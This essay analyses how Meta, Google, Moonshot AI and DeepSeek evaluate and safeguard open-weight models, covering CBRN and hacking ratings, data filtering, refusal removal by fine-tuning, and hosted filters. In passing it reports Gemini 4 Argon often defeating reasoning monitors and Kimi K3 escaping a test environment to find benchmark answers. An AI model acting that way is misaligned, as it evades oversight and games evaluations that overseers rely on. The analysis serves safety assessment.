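This is a serious argument about who should control AI, and published weights do make it harder for one company or government to cut people off. It is less convincing as a response to the risk Meta measured in April, because a balance of power restrains large, visible rivals who fear retaliation but would do much less to restrain a few people secretly trying to make a pathogen. Zuckerberg could reply that widely available AI also helps people develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, which is true, but those defences take time to build.

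Zuckerberg also proposed giving Meta's board the power to decide whether new models meet safety criteria that the board itself has approved, according to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site. He did not think that he or anyone else should have sole responsibility for how superintelligence develops. A board is further from the pressure to launch than the executives who build the models, although it still answers for the company's profits.

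Meta began modestly with Muse Glimmer, a small model developed in part from Muse Spark and released under Apache 2.0, the license OpenAI had used for gpt-oss. A small model made from a larger one can usually do less than the original, so a developer can reasonably infer some of the smaller model's ratings from the larger one's. If the larger model, without safeguards, cannot carry out a long attack on a computer network, the smaller one probably can't either.

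The inference doesn't work where the larger model got a high rating, as Muse Spark did in chemistry and biology. The smaller model might have lost most of that ability or only a little, so it needs its own tests in those fields. The inference also covers only the model as the developer made it. People can fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model much more cheaply than a very large one. A low rating inherited from a hosted model, which nobody outside could alter, leaves out one of the main ways the download could become more dangerous.

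Meta did not commit to publishing the weights of every later version. Constantin (2026) reported on 2 September, in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, that the company had released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish that model's weights.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta released the promised weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses about 42 billion at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. People without such machines can use it through companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, which run it on their own servers.

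The licence is stricter than Glimmer's. Many developers can use the model for free, but some commercial terms apply. Publishing the weights probably does little to reduce Meta's legal duties in Europe. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose a systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most powerful general models.

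#### What Meta changed in the weights

Meta gave Muse Spark 1.2 extra safety training after pretraining because open weights "carry their own considerations". *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta's PyTorch team, explains that the training makes the model more robust "as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta could not rely on its guardrails and monitoring once it released the weights, so it strengthened the safety training built into the model.

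The PyTorch team also writes that Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta hosts. They therefore probably learned from the same pretraining data, and Meta does not seem to have filtered that data more strictly for the downloadable model. Anything dangerous that the hosted model learned in pretraining is probably in the downloadable one too, even if that model refuses to reveal it. The shared base could also help attackers use the downloadable model to find jailbreaks that work on Muse Spark 1.3.

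The extra training should help most where users can't alter the weights. Even if a company offered Muse Spark Open through its own service without filters, its customers would still encounter the model's refusals. The training does less against someone who controls the machine and can fine-tune the model. The PyTorch team announced on release day that its TorchTitan software could already do this, including by reinforcement learning. Such tools are useful for ordinary customisation, and other developers would soon have written their own. But Meta can no longer assume, as it did in April, that attackers can't access the weights.

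The model's size gives some protection. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 1.6 terabytes, enough to fill 21 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training needs more memory than that. These requirements exclude most individuals but not a well-funded group, which could alter the model and share its copy.

#### The rating before safeguards, and the missing fine-tuning result

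Meta's announcement says that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It gives no chemical and biological rating for the model before safeguards and mentions no adversarial fine-tuning test. Meta refers readers to the model card on Hugging Face for detailed results and says a full evaluation report will be "available soon".

A model could meet the thresholds in two ways. Meta may have found that Muse Spark Open stays below high risk even without its refusals, as OpenAI concluded for gpt-oss. Or Meta may have found, as in April, that the model is high risk without safeguards and moderate or lower with them, in which case the rating would depend on refusals that a downloader can remove.

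The April results make the second explanation more likely. The original Muse Spark was high risk before safeguards, and Meta has announced nothing that would have made its successors worse at biology. Meta's emphasis on extra safety training also suggests that the training mattered to the decision. But this is an inference. Meta may have changed its thresholds when it renamed its rules the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It may also have given more weight to marginal risk, since an open-weight model had already matched Muse Spark on the attack tasks in April. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, a claim that doesn't rule out stronger Chinese ones.

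If Meta based the release on marginal risk, it would need to say so, because its April ratings measured something else. Justifying the release this way would also require comparing Muse Spark Open with the best downloadable models on biology, with refusals removed from all of them. Comparing general ability would be a poor substitute, because a model that writes better software is not necessarily better at explaining laboratory work.

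Meta could establish the rating before safeguards fairly easily. It already has the 44 attack tasks and a method for making a version of the model with little safety training, so it could rerun the tasks with a browser and other tools attached. A test like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning would take more work, since Meta would have to train an 816-billion-parameter model on expert biology tasks and measure the result. Meta has the computing power, and Muse Spark Open is a much stronger candidate for such a test than Code World Model was. The full assessment of new biological weapons that Meta postponed in April is also more relevant now that experts can attach their own software to the model.

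The hacking rating should also be reassessed. In April it was based on Muse Spark's failure to combine separate skills into a long attack. Meta built Muse Spark Open for long programming tasks, and PyTorch describes training it to plan over many steps and coordinate several copies of itself, which are close to the skills the original lacked. The April figures therefore can't show that the newer model is still too weak at hacking to be a concern.

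Publishing the full report after the model's release is also riskier with open weights than it was in April. The first Muse Spark report is dated almost three weeks after that model's launch, but Meta could still have tightened the guardrails if readers had found a serious mistake. METR and others found mistakes in OpenAI's tests before the release of gpt-oss. If outsiders find one in Meta's report on Muse Spark Open, they can persuade the company to test its next model differently, but copies of this one will already be in use.

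### Muse Wonder stays on Meta's servers

Shortly before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it hosted. According to TechCentral.ie, which cites Bloomberg, Wang said that Meta does not usually open its most advanced technology, for reasons related to security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. He expects open models to dominate the industry and wants that work to stay centred in the United States. He also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open, and welcomes that.

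Wang's position is hard to reconcile with some of Zuckerberg's public arguments. TechCentral.ie points out that Zuckerberg had recently suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta now does the same. Zuckerberg could defend this by saying that a strong open model is enough to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, even if the strongest model stays closed. That argument is less convincing the larger the gap between the two models.

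Withholding only the most advanced model is also a different rule from withholding models that are dangerous without hosted safeguards. Muse Spark 1.2 was among Meta's most advanced models when it appeared in early August, and about ten weeks later a version of it was available for download. Meta had launched a stronger model by then, but Muse Spark 1.2's underlying abilities had not declined. If Meta opens each model once it has a better one, its open models will improve along with its hosted ones, a few months behind.

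A delay like this has some safety value because Meta can watch how people misuse the hosted model, improve its refusals and give defenders time to prepare before it releases the weights. Ten weeks is enough to patch software flaws that a model has helped to find, but far too short to develop a vaccine. So for biological risks, the delay is a poor substitute for a finding that the model is safe without its safeguards.

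Meta has released no performance data for Muse Wonder, according to TechCentral.ie, so outsiders can't yet measure how far ahead of Muse Spark Open it is.

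## Google: Gemini on its servers, Gemma for download

Google keeps its hosted and downloadable models in two separate families, whereas Muse Spark Open is a version of a model that Meta also hosts. Google runs Gemini, its strongest line, on its own servers and publishes the weights of Gemma, a smaller line. It built the April 2026 generation, Gemma 4, from the research and technology behind Gemini 3, according to Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*. The models have between 2.3 and 31 billion parameters. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that the largest takes up about 19 gigabytes of memory when compressed, so a powerful home computer can run it.

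### How Google rates a model

Google compares its most capable models with Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, defines these as levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the critical level for CBRN weapons, called uplift level 1, if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with what they could do without generative AI.

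Version 3.1 also introduced a lower Tracked Capability Level for CBRN attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels because a model could cross a critical level before its next full assessment.

Google considers a model acceptable to release if it reaches none of these levels. If a model reaches a misuse level, Google develops safeguards such as monitoring, account moderation and identity checks, tests them, and has an internal body decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. Google rates a model by its absolute risk, but when deciding whether to release it, Google may rely on marginal risk, which takes into account how dangerous other public models already are.

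### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Argon

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, passed the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' archive page *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the model had reached several alert thresholds, all of which Gemini 3 Pro had already reached, and complained that Google gave no details.

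Google was less confident about its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, which it introduced on 30 September. In its safety report, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google acknowledges that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" CBRN uplift level 1 for biological information, or the critical level for hacking. OpenAI made a stronger statement about ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as having reached High. The practical result was similar, because Google added safeguards in response to its own finding.

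Google first gave Argon only to vetted security professionals in its Fairwind programme, a restriction that The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* attributes to the model's hacking ability. About two weeks later, on 13 October, Google opened the model to paying subscribers and developers, and Dragan and Popa (2026) described its approach to safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

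Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three layers of protection against jailbreaks. Google first analyses the request and the surrounding conversation. Components inside the model then look for dangerous requests that appear harmless. Finally, a monitor follows the model's reasoning and can interrupt a conversation that becomes dangerous. Google also scans for misuse after launch and acts against accounts. According to Punto Informatico, Argon blocks more CBRN prompts than earlier Gemini models did.

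Like OpenAI with gpt-oss, Google avoids training Argon directly against its reasoning monitors, so that the written reasoning stays useful for monitoring. The other layers are still worth keeping because thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has an incentive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on external CBRN testing, how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, and whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. It is 217 pages long, but thezvi found it frustrating because many scores lacked the context needed to interpret them and Google described its safeguards only vaguely to protect trade secrets.

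Google released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in a similar way. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reported that Google would give it to a group of security defenders first and refine the safeguards before widening access. Without guardrails, Carbon scored 88.2 per cent on a test of finding flaws in real software.

### What Google filtered out of Gemma 4

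Google DeepMind reports in the Gemma 4 model card that it filtered the training data for child sexual abuse material at several stages, removed certain personal information and other sensitive data, and filtered for quality and safety in line with its policies. The Gemma team says it also removed test questions so the models could not score well by having seen the answers.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure about Gemma 4 for the European market, is no more specific. It says filtering "may" remove pornographic, violent or child abuse content. Google doesn't mention CBRN material in any of these documents.

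The general safety filter could still have caught some of it. Google's content policies forbid instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, which would presumably include a bomb-making manual but probably not a virology paper, because the paper contains legitimate science. OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss targeted hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and the filters in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues targeted documents of this kind.

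Google has good reasons to remove child abuse material whether or not anyone tampers with the model. But the filters it describes are weak evidence that Gemma 4 lacks knowledge that would help someone make a weapon.

### What Google tested

Google used automated tests and human evaluators to check whether Gemma 4 would produce child abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech or harassment. It ran the tests without safety filters, as a downloader might run the model. Google reports "minimal policy violations" at every model size and major improvements over Gemma 3, but it gives no violation rates.

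These tests measure what the released models will write. Google has published no CBRN results for Gemma 4 and no tests of a version fine-tuned to be dangerous. OpenAI ran that kind of test on gpt-oss.

An attacker may not even need to remove the refusals. Google publishes each Gemma 4 model in an instruction-tuned version for conversation and a pre-trained version, which has not gone through the later training that teaches a model to follow Google's policies. The pre-trained version mostly continues text, so it is awkward to use as a chatbot, but developers can train it to follow instructions using ordinary, harmless examples. Hugging Face counted about 803,000 downloads of the pre-trained 31-billion-parameter model in one month, presumably mostly by people who wanted a clean starting point for their own products.

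The data filter matters more for the pre-trained version because it is the only one of Google's documented safeguards that clearly applies there. If the filter missed hazardous biology, refusal training can't stop this version from producing it.

### Do weaker models need lighter tests?

When Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said that it tested more capable models more intensively, and that thorough tests of stronger models often helped it assess weaker ones. Because Gemma 3 was better at science than earlier Gemma models, Google tested its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) subjects directly, using multiple-choice questions, and judged that knowledge to be low.

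The Gemma team doesn't repeat this argument for Gemma 4 and instead claims that the model "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". This may refer only to the tests of harmful content, which are the ones Google describes. If it also covers the CBRN tests, Google has not published the results. The team also mentions "targeted safety testing" and safeguards "proportionate to potential risks", which suggests that it still adjusts its effort to a model's abilities.

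Google's framework requires a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model, defined as one whose general abilities come near or exceed those of Google's other models. For models below the frontier, Google may run a quicker check to see whether they need the full assessment. Gemma 4 was probably below the frontier when it came out, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was available, but Google doesn't say which procedure it followed.

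Lighter tests are reasonable if a stronger related model has already passed the heavier ones. If Gemini 3.1 Pro could not meaningfully help someone make a weapon, a smaller model built from similar research probably couldn't either. As with Muse Glimmer, however, this reasoning covers only the model as the developer made it. People who download Gemma can alter its weights, which Google's customers could not do with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

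Google said it tested Gemma 3 for CBRN risks because the model's science skills had improved, and that reason applies even more strongly to Gemma 4. On the GPQA science questions, Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model scored 42.4 per cent, while Gemma 4's largest model scored 84.3 per cent and its smallest 43.4 per cent. If that reason justified the tests in 2025, it justified them again in 2026, and Google should have published the results.

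Gemma 4 also compares well with gpt-oss-120b, which scored 80.1 per cent on the same questions in OpenAI's tests. The two companies may have run the tests differently, and a good score on science questions doesn't show that a model can help with a weapon. But OpenAI thought a model at about this level should be tested before release by fine-tuning it to be dangerous. Google would need evidence about biology in particular to argue that Gemma 4 was too weak to be worth testing this way.

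Google will also find it harder to justify the next Gemma release by pointing to a stronger related model. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the critical level in biology, so a future Gemma model built from Argon's research would need its own results instead of relying on Argon's.

### What the framework allows

Google's framework acknowledges that releasing weights "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model", but it doesn't prohibit Google from publishing a model that has reached a critical level.

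Before Google releases a model that has reached a misuse level, the framework requires that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level and that Google has adequately protected the weights against theft. Google can meet the theft condition by judging that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

That exception makes sense, because there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download. But the condition about safeguards still applies, and most of the safeguards Google lists, such as monitoring and account moderation, don't work on a downloaded model. If Google applied both conditions strictly, it could hardly ever publish a model at a critical level unless similarly capable models with weak safeguards were already public, which the framework counts as a reason to consider the added risk low.

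OpenAI's rule for gpt-oss was stricter in principle, since the model had to stay below High even after malicious fine-tuning. Google leaves itself room to weigh benefits against risks, but it doesn't say what evidence it would need, who would decide or whether it would assume that attackers will fine-tune the model. In a passage about AI research, Google says testing requires caution because others may put far more effort than it does into bringing out a model's abilities, and this concern is especially relevant to open weights.

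### ShieldGemma

Google offers developers a downloadable classifier, ShieldGemma, which it first published in 2024. The text version checks whether a message or an answer contains sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech or harassment. Its successor, ShieldGemma 2, checks images.

A company that wants to use the text version has to download it and run it alongside its main model. For each message, the company's software gives ShieldGemma the text and a written rule, and ShieldGemma outputs "yes" if the text breaks the rule or "no" if it doesn't. The software can also read the probability of a "yes" as a score between 0 and 1. The company decides which score is too high and what happens next, such as blocking the answer or passing it to a person.

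A homework app that blocks everything scoring above 0.3 will catch more harmful answers than one that blocks above 0.8, but it will also refuse more harmless questions. Google makes this kind of choice itself for Gemini.

ShieldGemma's rule on dangerous content covers harm to oneself or others, with examples such as weapons, terrorism and suicide. It was not designed as a biosecurity filter, and a scientific question about modifying a virus might not break the rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, can apply a detailed policy that a developer has written. Each model protects users only if their provider has decided to run it.

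### How much the difference in ability explains

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN rating | Google cannot rule out that it approaches the critical level in biology | None published |
| Hazardous material in the training data | Google mentions filtering the data but gives few details | Filters for child abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety; no mention of CBRN |
| Checks on requests and answers | Classifiers, internal detectors and reasoning monitors | Whatever the person running it installs |
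| Control over users | Account enforcement and a programme for vetted defenders | None |
| Outside CBRN testing | Yes | None reported |
| Test of a version fine-tuned for danger | Not a route open to its users, who do not get the weights | None reported |

Google restricted early access to Argon and strengthened its defences against biological and hacking requests because Argon is more capable. A model well below the critical levels doesn't need a programme for vetted defenders.

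Google (2026) describes the safety filters around the models in its products as an ordinary way to enforce its content policies, and doesn't tie them to a critical level. Google could run the same filters around Gemma 4 in its own app, so Gemini has classifiers and account controls because of where it runs rather than its ability.

Google has published no CBRN results for Gemma 4, although it could test the model whether or not it hosts it. It already has CBRN tests for Gemini, so running them on Gemma 4 would cost little. Fine-tuning the model to be dangerous would cost more, but Google pretrained the largest Gemma 4 model on 10,240 of its own chips and could afford it. Google may have done both privately. If so, publishing the scores would let outsiders check whether Gemma 4 is too weak to need more protection.

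### What Google leaves out

Google doesn't report how much data its filters removed, or whether it checked what the models still knew afterwards. Hazardous knowledge could also have entered Gemma 4 through the training data that Google generated with Gemini 3 models, because a stronger model can restate facts that a filter has removed from web pages. Google doesn't say whether it screened this synthetic text for dangerous science, or what subjects the text covers. The risk is probably small if the text consists mainly of mathematics and programming exercises.

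The Gemma team also promises to monitor "downstream model usage" without explaining how it would do so on private computers. The model card mentions only a way for users to report misuse.

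## Moonshot AI: removing hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, measured the effect of filtering hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google has not reported measuring the effect of its filtering for Gemma 4. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November, which it did, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported.

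K3.1 Pro is a continuation of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights Moonshot had published that summer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the improvement mainly to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields.

### Where the skill came from

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest outside account of how Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training. As Moonshot scaled up the later training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

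Mid-training comes between pretraining and the final stages of training. The model still learns by predicting the next fragment of text, but from a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, often with a lot of code and mathematics. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an ordinary coding task might depend on whether the model's software passes its tests, and the reward for a security task on whether the model's code takes control of a flawed program.

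Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That seems right for the hacking text, which came in with general coding data. Maier is being more generous about the reinforcement learning, since someone at Moonshot must have built or accepted tasks that reward security work, even if those tasks drew little attention among hundreds of fields.

Removing material this late can't take away what K3 learned in pretraining, so K3.1 Pro presumably retains what the older model learned about memory errors and past attacks. The biology filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested were meant to keep knowledge out from the start, whereas Moonshot only limited how much its model practised and extended what it had already learned. Moonshot's approach is cheaper because a developer can rerun the later stages without paying for another pretraining run, which probably made it affordable for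 Moonshot to train a comparison version.

Hacking is also harder to isolate than a laboratory procedure because much of exploit writing is ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, testing a guess, fixing what failed and trying again. Moonshot kept the training for all of those skills and added more.

### 90.5 per cent and 81.0 per cent

Moonshot measured the effect on an internal benchmark called xdev-bench-hard, which tests whether a model can write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as Node.js and the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chose, with its usual protections on. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0 per cent.

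The hint makes this mainly a test of exploiting flaws, though The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes it as a test of both finding and exploiting them. Skill at exploiting flaws is dangerous on its own because many organisations take weeks to install a fix after a flaw becomes public. An attacker who can quickly turn the announcement into a working exploit can attack them during that time.

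Scores for other models come from the table in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, and from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. ExploitBench and ExploitGym are also benchmarks of exploit writing.

| Model | xdev-bench-hard | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, test version with the security material | 90.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
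| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 57.1% | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 33.3% | Not in the table | Not in the table |
| GPT-6 Astra (hosted) | Not reported | 100 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (hosted) | Not reported | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (hosted) | Not reported | 83.0 | 30.4 |

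The comparison is useful because the two versions of K3.1 Pro apparently differ only in the security material. OpenAI had to compare gpt-oss with a different model, o4-mini, to guess the effect of its biology downsampling. Removing the security material had a small effect. The test version scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the removal eliminated 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth. The rest came from training that Moonshot kept.

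The drop may also be less certain than it looks. All five scores on xdev-bench-hard fit a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 12, 17, 18 and 19 solved, though 42 or 63 tasks would fit as well. If there were 21, the two versions differ by only two tasks. If they were equally skilled and agreed on every other task, chance alone would favour the test version on both of those tasks one time in four. Less security training plausibly makes a model worse at security, but a two-task gap would be weak evidence of it.

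On the other hand, allowing three attempts may hide part of the loss. If all tasks were equally hard and every attempt independent, the test version would succeed about 54 per cent of the time on a single attempt and the released version about 43 per cent. Under the same assumptions, an attacker could recover most of the lost skill by giving the released version a fourth attempt, which would raise its success rate to 89 per cent. Real retries are seldom independent, so the gain would be smaller.

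Moonshot removed the hacking text and the hacking tasks together, so its comparison can't show which mattered more. A developer copying the method would need to know, because cleaning a large text collection and dropping a list of tasks take very different amounts of work.

### The cost to ordinary coding

Moonshot's published coding scores are for the released version. Without the test version's scores on the same benchmarks, nobody outside the company can tell how much the removal hurt coding performance.

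Removing the hacking material can't have severely weakened K3.1 Pro's coding ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks, Moonshot AI reports 65.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own long-horizon coding test, the model scored 61.2 per cent, up from K3's 55.95. It was much weaker on Program Bench, with 31.5 per cent against Opus 5.5's 65.0, but there is no way to tell whether the missing security data contributed.

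These are the company's own figures, and Maier points out that the rivals' scores come from a mixture of leaderboards, other companies' documents and Moonshot's own runs. Some independent support comes from Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users react during long tasks. According to IT之家, K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. Its reliability at running system commands rose from 4.5 per cent below the average model to 7.9 per cent above it. Customers benefit from this reliability, but attackers' tools need it too.

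### What "the absolute frontier" means

Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rule compares a model with the strongest that anyone has released, so it is a kind of marginal-risk rule with an unusual baseline, not a limit on absolute risk. Moonshot defends K3.1 Pro by saying that it remains behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months.

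The baseline is unusual because it includes hosted models such as Astra, whose full hacking skills OpenAI does not offer to the public. Counting Astra as already available makes the added risk look smaller than it is, because a criminal who gets nothing useful from Astra gains a great deal from a weaker model he can download and run privately.

How K3.1 Pro compares with other open-weight models depends on the test. On xdev-bench-hard, the removal took it from perhaps one task above DeepSeek's model to perhaps one task below. On ExploitBench, it scored 20 points above GLM-5.3, but DeepSeek's model has no score on that test. K3.1 Pro may therefore be the strongest open-weight model at some kinds of exploit writing and still meet Moonshot's rule.

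The rule may not have required the removal. No model can beat Astra's score of 100 on ExploitBench, and Astra's score on ExploitGym is twice that of K3.1 Pro. The test version would probably have scored below Astra too. Moonshot may have wanted a margin of safety, or worried about the one test on which its model was already solving nine tasks in ten.

The rule also has no fixed ceiling, because the permitted level for open weights rises as hosted models improve, much as it does when each open release becomes the baseline for the next. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in hacking, so the frontier that Moonshot promises not to extend is already above High, the level at which OpenAI's test for gpt-oss would have blocked publication. A model could stay behind Astra and still be High. K3.1 Pro is plausibly High, since it can write exploits for the Linux kernel, but the rule does not require Moonshot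 to check.

Moonshot's argument for gradual release has some merit. Open weights let more organisations check their own software, including the old systems Moonshot mentions, which rarely get a security review. A three-month lag also gives defenders time to use stronger hosted models first. But the lag helps only if someone uses it to fix the flaws, and those old systems are the least likely to be fixed in time. Attackers can download the same model and use it to inspect them.

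The claimed lag is hard to judge. Astra was only seven weeks old when K3.1 Pro came out, so the three-month claim must be based on older models. Maier notes that outsiders cannot check the key comparison because it uses an internal benchmark.

Moonshot had reasons besides safety to show restraint. A week before the launch, China had proposed export controls that, according to The Indian Express, would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for discovering vulnerabilities. In July the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, Constantin reports, and in August K3 drew criticism for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. These pressures make it harder to read the removal as purely a judgement about risk.

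Moonshot's rule covers only hacking, and accounts of the launch describe no similar removal for biology. K3.1 Pro scored 80.6 on BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that doesn't measure weapons knowledge, against 81.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. It trails the best hosted models only slightly on that benchmark but by a wide margin in exploit writing.

### The hosted version

Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own service twelve days before publishing the weights, under the same name and with the same reported score of 81.0, so the hosted model also appears to have been trained without the hacking material. Maier writes that the company removed the data "for the open-weight release", which leaves a small possibility that the hosted model was trained on it.

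If the hosted and downloadable models are the same, Moonshot accepted a weaker model on its own servers because it was also releasing the weights. It could have hosted a stronger version for vetted security teams, as OpenAI does, which would have suited its argument about defenders. But running two versions of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model is expensive, and customers who test on Moonshot's API before installing the weights themselves would expect both to behave the same way.

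Moonshot has said much less about the safeguards around its service than about its training data. The best evidence comes from *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), which compared the earlier K3 on Moonshot's service, where a provider's filter was active, with the official weights running on another company's servers without one. So Moonshot filters its hosted model, or did at the time of the audit. But the audit ran the hosted version with reasoning on and the other with reasoning off, so a difference between them could come from either the filter or the reasoning setting.

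The filter did little to prevent hacking. British and American government testers examined K3 before Moonshot published its weights, so they must have used a hosted copy. TechInformed reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The filter may have targeted other content, or the testers may have had a way around it. Nobody has published a similar test of the service that now runs K3.1 Pro.

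### What outsiders have tested

No independent group has yet published a test of K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, but tests of K3 provide a baseline. The government testers gave K3 32 per cent on ExploitBench, and NIST, the US standards agency, noted that this beat GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. K3 never gained full control in 41 tasks on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 considerably more reliable over long sessions than earlier open-weight models, but in some runs it did useful vulnerability research without turning it into a working attack.

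If the ExploitBench figures are comparable, K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score within about three months, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training. The improvement came in the step where K3 had been weakest.

The Decoder offered a possible reason for K3's weakness. A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, but Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain few working exploits. If Moonshot did use such answers, which is unproven, then Anthropic's classifiers kept hacking skill out of Moonshot's downloadable model for a while. K3.1 Pro's rise from 33.3 to 81.0 per cent suggests that Moonshot's own training has since made up much of the difference.

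### Training the skill back in

Moonshot is not known to have tried to restore the removed skill by fine-tuning, as OpenAI does in its malicious fine-tuning test. Moonshot's comparison shows how the model behaves as released, but not how long the reduction in skill would last under further training.

The hardware is the main obstacle. According to IT之家, the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes in their full format, which would fill the memory of 70 processors with 80 gigabytes each before any training began. Even a heavily compressed copy needs 1.4 terabytes. The licence is no obstacle. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence allows users to modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, with two commercial conditions that apply to large companies.

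An attacker would find training material more easily than in biology. Descriptions of disclosed flaws and the code that fixes them are public, and a computer can check whether an exploit works, so an attacker could build reinforcement-learning tasks without expert graders. OpenAI gained little when it trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, but that model failed mostly because it planned poorly and used tools clumsily. K3.1 Pro is much better at both, so specialist training might have more effect. Moonshot's test version shows that the same base model can reach at least 90.5 per cent.

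Most attackers would have little reason to bother, because the version they can download already solves four tasks in five.

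## DeepSeek: a filter on the hosted service but not on the download

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, publishes the weights of its main models and also runs them in its own app and API. It says its hosted service has an outer filter that the downloaded weights lack. It has tested the same models with and without that filter, so its figures measure the filter's effect unusually directly.

DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025, and the safety figures came later. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team clarified its account of the model's safety in response to peer reviewers, before Nature published the paper that September. The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), includes scores that the team took from a public leaderboard in April, so the team could not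 have used at least those scores when it decided to release the weights.

### A keyword list and a second model

DeepSeek calls its filter a risk control system. After each exchange, the system checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and the answer to V3, a general DeepSeek model, with eleven written rules. V3 analyses the exchange and lists the numbers of any rules the answer breaks. The system then decides whether to retract the exchange.

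One rule covers weapons, drugs, controlled biochemicals and hacking. Others forbid profanity, lottery predictions, advice on bypassing network restrictions, and anything contrary to local law and policy. Under the first rule, V3 must watch for jailbreaks and count dangerous content as a violation even if the answer includes a disclaimer.

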